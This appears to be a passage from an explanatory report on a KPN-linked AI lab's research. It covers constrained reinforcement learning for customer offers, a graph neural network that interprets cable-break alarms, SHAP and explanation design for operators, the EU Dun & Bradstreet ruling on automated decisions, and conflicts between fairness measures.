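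The 2024 results look somewhat stronger because the comparison leaves out a method called ConRL. In the 2023 version, ConRL performed as well as PSConRL on the small Marsrover map, though much worse on Box. It may have been left out because it was originally designed for tasks that end and restart.

### Whom the limits protect

All the tests of PSConRL used simulations, not KPN customers. Applying it to customers would require a much larger model, because twenty yes-or-no facts about a person give more than a million possible states. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, so a company would have to group customers into far fewer types, which would make the offers less personal.

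The system can also break its limits while it learns. In a simulation this does no harm, but real customers would get the extra calls. C-UCRL is guaranteed to stay within the limits, but only if the company already knows a safe policy and how customers move between states.

A limit may not protect every customer, even when the system meets it. For example, a limit of an average of one call per customer per week allows ten calls to one person and none to nine others. To prevent this, the company would need a separate cap for each person and checks on how different groups fare.

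The method treats all limits the same way, whether they cap unwanted calls or KPN's spending on discounts, so it protects customers only if someone at the company chooses a limit that protects them.

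## How does the lab try to make models explainable and fair?

Explainable AI methods show a person why a model gave a particular output. In Henry Maathuis's cable-break project at KPN, that person is a network operator. When alarms come in, the operator has to decide whether a cable has broken and needs a mechanic or the cause, such as a power outage, will pass by itself.

In late 2024 KPN still used fixed decision rules to interpret the alarms. According to an ICAI article from that November, the rules misjudge some cases, so a mechanic may travel for nothing or a real break may go unnoticed while customers stay offline. The article adds that the rules fit KPN's current devices and may stop working when the company replaces those devices.

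### Reading alarms as a pattern

Maathuis is exploring graph neural networks, models that learn from items and the links between them. They suit this problem because an operator often can't tell much from a single alarm without knowing what the neighbouring devices are doing.

In a hypothetical network, two cables leave an exchange, H. One runs to device A and on to B, and the other runs to C and on to D. The monitoring system raises an alarm for each device that stops responding. If the cable between H and A breaks, the system raises alarms for A and B. If the power fails in the street where B and D stand, it raises alarms for B and D. Both incidents cause two alarms, including one for B, so neither the number of alarms nor B's alarm can distinguish a cable break from a power outage.

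A graph neural network describes each device's state with a set of numbers. In repeated rounds, it updates each device's numbers using those of the devices linked to it. The table shows one round with a simple rule. Each device starts with 1 if it has an alarm and 0 if it doesn't, then adds its neighbours' values to its own.

| Device | Linked to | Cable break, before → after | Power outage, before → after |
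|---|---|---|---|
| H | A and C | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| A | H and B | 1 → 2 | 0 → 1 |
| B | A | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| C | H and D | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| D | C | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

After one round, B's value is 2 for the break and 1 for the outage. After four rounds, B's value also reflects what happened at D, at the far end of the other cable. A real model learns from past incidents how much weight to give each piece of information, rather than just adding. A final step then turns the devices' numbers into an estimate of how likely a break is.

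The method can only separate incidents that leave different traces. If the cable between A and B breaks, only B stops responding. The same happens if only B loses power, so the model would need other information to distinguish the two, such as the type or timing of the alarm.

The model applies the same learned rule at every device, so it may work better than KPN's current rules when the network layout changes. New devices that send unfamiliar alarms would probably still require new training data. Work on the Dutch medium-voltage electricity grid provides some evidence that the approach is practical. Researchers at Radboud University tested a graph neural network on the grid, and the grid operator Alliander has begun to introduce it, but that model assesses reliability and doesn't interpret alarms.

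### Explaining one prediction

An operator who sees only "cable break, 80%" cannot tell a good prediction from a bad one. Maathuis distinguishes explanation methods that work with any model from those designed for one model or type of model.

LIME and SHAP are the best-known general explanation methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs by measuring how much each one contributes.

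For example, a model might estimate the chance of a break at 10% with no alarms, 30% with an alarm only at A, 20% with an alarm only at B, and 80% with both. Adding A's alarm first raises the estimate by 20 percentage points, and adding it after B's raises it by 60. SHAP averages the two increases, giving A's alarm a score of 40. For B's alarm the increases are 10 and 50, so its score is 30. The two scores add up to 70, the full rise from 10% to 80%. With 20 possible alarms there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually has to estimate the scores.

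In this example, an operator would want to know that it is mainly the combination of alarms that points to a break, but the two scores don't show this. Separately, the alarms raise the estimate by 20 and 10 points, but together they raise it by 70. A method designed for graph neural networks could highlight the link between A and B. Pujol-Perich (2021) presented one for communication networks, called NetXplain, partly in response to the industry's doubts about models it can't inspect. But a company that switches to another type of model may need a new explanation method.

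Both kinds of method explain the model, not the network. A high score for A's alarm means the alarm pushed the model towards predicting a break, but that prediction may be wrong.

### Designing the explanation for an operator

Most explanation tools serve the engineers who build models. Maathuis wants to develop a framework for designing explanations that suit the people who use the models' output. It would combine research on cognitive biases (common errors of judgement), interface design and how people make decisions.

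Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. An operator who first sees an 80% chance of a break may look only for alarms that support it. The interface could instead show the alarms first, prompt the operator for a judgement, and then reveal the prediction. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. It takes extra time, which matters when customers are offline.

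*Formalizing explanation design through interaction patterns in human-AI decision support* (Maathuis, Kolkman and colleagues, 2025) describes Explanation Stream Patterns, which set out the order in which a system presents its explanations. One technique is progressive disclosure, where users see a short reason first and can open the details. The patterns draw on a study with experts from several fields, not on a trial with KPN's operators.

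For the cable-break case, Maathuis planned to compare his designs with two simpler screens. One would show only the model's output and a confidence score, to test whether an explanation helps. The other would add a raw technical explanation, to test whether adapting the explanation to the operator makes a difference. The measures could include task performance, satisfaction and trust.

Task performance matters most of these, because trust can rise while decisions get worse. If a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, an operator who always accepts its answer makes 10 mistakes. An operator who trusts the model less, and corrects six of its errors but overrules two correct predictions, makes only six.

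### What Maathuis has published since

Kim, Maathuis and Sent's literature review, *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024), examined 73 papers that tested explanations with users and identified 30 components that make an explanation meaningful to them. Maathuis, Kim and colleagues followed it with a practical tool, *Checklist for evaluating the meaningfulness of AI system explanations for internal users* (2025). The internal users are non-technical staff such as insurance claims assessors.

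The most detailed test so far took place in finance. In *Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues, 2026), three underwriters at a business lender and three consultants at a car insurer compared up to five designs for each of four types of explanation and rated every design on 11 criteria. In a separate workshop, two consultants, a compliance officer and a developer each divided 100 imaginary dollars among the designs of each type.

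| Type of explanation | Invented loan example | How the preferences compared |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | "Low turnover counted most against this loan." | The lender's staff and the workshop chose the same design, which came a close second at the insurer |
| Counterfactual | "With €20,000 more turnover, the system would have approved it." | One design came first or joint first in all three groups |
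| Rules | "Turnover is below the €100,000 minimum." | The workshop's favourite was last at the insurer and joint last at the lender |
| Similar cases | "Four of six similar firms failed to repay." | The workshop's favourite was last at both companies |

Maathuis and colleagues conclude that users prefer short, visual explanations, while the other professionals often want more complete ones. They find the difference especially clear for rules, but workshop participants gave their favourite rule explanation an average of $32.50 and the users' favourite almost as much, $31.25. The two groups disagreed more over how to show similar cases, for which users preferred graphical risk plots and workshop participants preferred tables.

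Ease of use was linked to the users' choices at both companies, with correlations of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Conciseness was more strongly linked to their choices at the insurer (0.56) than at the lender (0.26). But in 10 of 24 comparisons, eight of them at the insurer, participants preferred a design other than the one they had rated highest overall.

Six users are too few to establish general preferences, and the study didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. It was also part of a separate project, FIN-X, which the Dutch research funder SIA paid for. KPN wasn't one of the companies tested.

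Some lessons could still apply to KPN. Workshop participants worried that designs showing only risk factors would encourage users to accept a negative result without question. A cable-break screen would have the same problem if it listed only the evidence for a break, so it should also show the signs of an outage.

Under the 2024 plan, a technical paper on the cable-break model was due that December and a user test was due in 2025. Neither has been found. Henry Maathuis's page at HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht lists no publication on cable breaks, but it also omits some of his other work. There is therefore no published figure for the model's accuracy or for the number of wasted trips it could prevent.

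### What the law requires

The lab's legal-transparency project has no known publications. The closest related work by a lab member is *Guideline for user interface design of explainable AI* (2025), by Leijnen, Maathuis and colleagues. It is meant to help designers comply with the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

The GDPR's strictest rules apply when a system makes a decision about someone without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person has explicitly consented. The person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, they can also give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

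In a telecom case, C-203/22, the EU's highest court explained what "meaningful information" includes. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it gave her contradicted the refusal by suggesting very good credit.

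The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" in such cases. The company must explain which personal data it used and how, clearly enough for the person to contest the decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use them. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

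An adequate answer might therefore read: "Your score was 540 and we require 600. Two missed payments last year lowered it by 80 points. Without them, we would have accepted you." This is a counterfactual explanation, one of the types in the finance study. Seven experts ranked the requirements for that study, and helping people understand how to change a decision came first, with a score of 1.8 out of 2. A list of SHAP scores wouldn't necessarily tell the customer how to change the decision.

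Companies can't refuse to explain just because the method is a trade secret. They have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling would matter to KPN if the company let a system refuse contracts by itself. It doesn't cover Maathuis's first case, because the cable-break model makes no decision about a person and an operator has the final say. KPN explains that model for practical reasons and because of its own policy. Choosing who gets a small discount probably falls outside these rules too, since it rarely affects anyone as much as refusing a phone contract does.

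### Fairness in KPN's AI governance

A decision can be unfair even if its explanation is clear and accurate. Niels Scholten, the lab's fairness researcher, is working with industry partners on a general framework for people who build critical models, and on special solutions for cases it doesn't fit, according to his JADS profile, *Niels Scholten*. The profile lists no publications, and none by him on this subject were found.

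His known practical contribution is the advice he was to give during KPN's move to a new governance system in late 2024. He expected many of the company's data scientists to be critically examining the risks of their own models for the first time.

*Bringing AI in KPN Strategy* (Van der Meer, 2025) describes three parts of that governance. KPN defines who is accountable for each AI project, assesses every use against the company's responsible-AI values, and keeps a central overview of all its AI. The assessment includes the question of how to make sure a model's decisions are fair. The presentation doesn't explain how KPN measures fairness, and no public source describes a model that the company changed because of Scholten's advice.

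One reason to check models for bias is the number of people they can affect. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) points out that a prejudiced recruiter can judge a few dozen résumés a day, while a biased system can process thousands in moments. It adds that models can treat people unfairly even when their predictions aren't about individuals. The cable-break model could be unfair if it missed more breaks in areas with older equipment, because people there would wait longer for repairs.

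### Why fairness measures conflict

Consider an offer that 40% of one customer group and 20% of another would respond to. For both groups, a model finds 75% of the people who would respond and wrongly picks 10% of those who wouldn't. With 1,000 customers in each group, the results are:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would respond | 400 | 200 |
| Correctly picked | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly picked | 60 | 80 |
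| Total picked | 360 (36%) | 230 (23%) |
| Share of those picked who would respond | 83% | 65% |

The model meets one definition of fairness, equal error rates, but not two others, which require that both groups be equally likely to get the offer and that being picked mean the same thing in both.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Let t be the share of responders the model finds and f the share of other people it wrongly picks. The model then selects 0.4t + 0.6f of the first group and 0.2t + 0.8f of the second. These are equal only if t = f, in which case the model picks responders no more often than anyone else and is useless for finding them.

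KPN could instead pick 130 more people from the second group. But only 50 responders remain in that group, so even a perfect choice would add 80 people who wouldn't respond. The model would then wrongly pick 20% of non-responders in the second group, twice the rate in the first group.

The choice of fairness measure depends on what the model is for. If it decides who gets discounts, the second group may reasonably object to getting fewer. If it decides whom to call during dinner, people may care more about unwanted calls. The uplift approach complicates the choice because an offer does not always change the behaviour of customers who would respond to it.

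Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) has a decision tree for choosing a definition of fairness, which analysts then use to compare the model's performance across groups. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that such measures can show the size of a difference but not whether there is a good reason for it. She also warns against forcing a model to select groups equally, because there are countless ways to do that. KPN could reach equal rates by selecting 130 more people from the second group or 130 fewer from the first, but selecting fewer would help nobody.

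The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which commissioned Weerts's report on the subject, advises organisations to include at least a legal expert, a specialist in the field and a data scientist in the analysis. Scholten's framework would therefore be most useful if it also helped data scientists recognise when someone else should decide a question.

### Testing for bias without sensitive data

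To compare groups, KPN has to know who belongs to each one. It may have customers' ages, but a telecom company has little reason to record their ethnicity or religion, and the GDPR gives such data special protection. The lab's work on anonymisation can make these comparisons harder, because it can remove personal details that a fairness test needs.

Leaving ethnicity or gender out of a model doesn't make it fair, since other details can reveal them. *Fair Machine Learning combats biases*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a way to make such details less revealing, for example by replacing a postcode with a neighbourhood or city. The method changes the data as little as possible while making a person's gender hard to infer. But someone still needs to know people's true genders to check that it worked.

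KPN could estimate group membership from postcodes, but errors in those estimates would make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose the two groups in the example are the same size and the estimate is right for 80% of the people in each. If the errors are unrelated to the model's choices, the selection rates would appear to be 33.4% and 25.6% instead of 36% and 23%. The measured gap would be 7.8 percentage points instead of 13.

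A voluntary survey would give more accurate information about the people who answered, but they might differ from those who didn't. KPN could also let an independent organisation hold the sensitive data and report only group totals. That would keep individual answers away from KPN's marketing staff, but KPN would still need customers' consent or another legal basis for the test.
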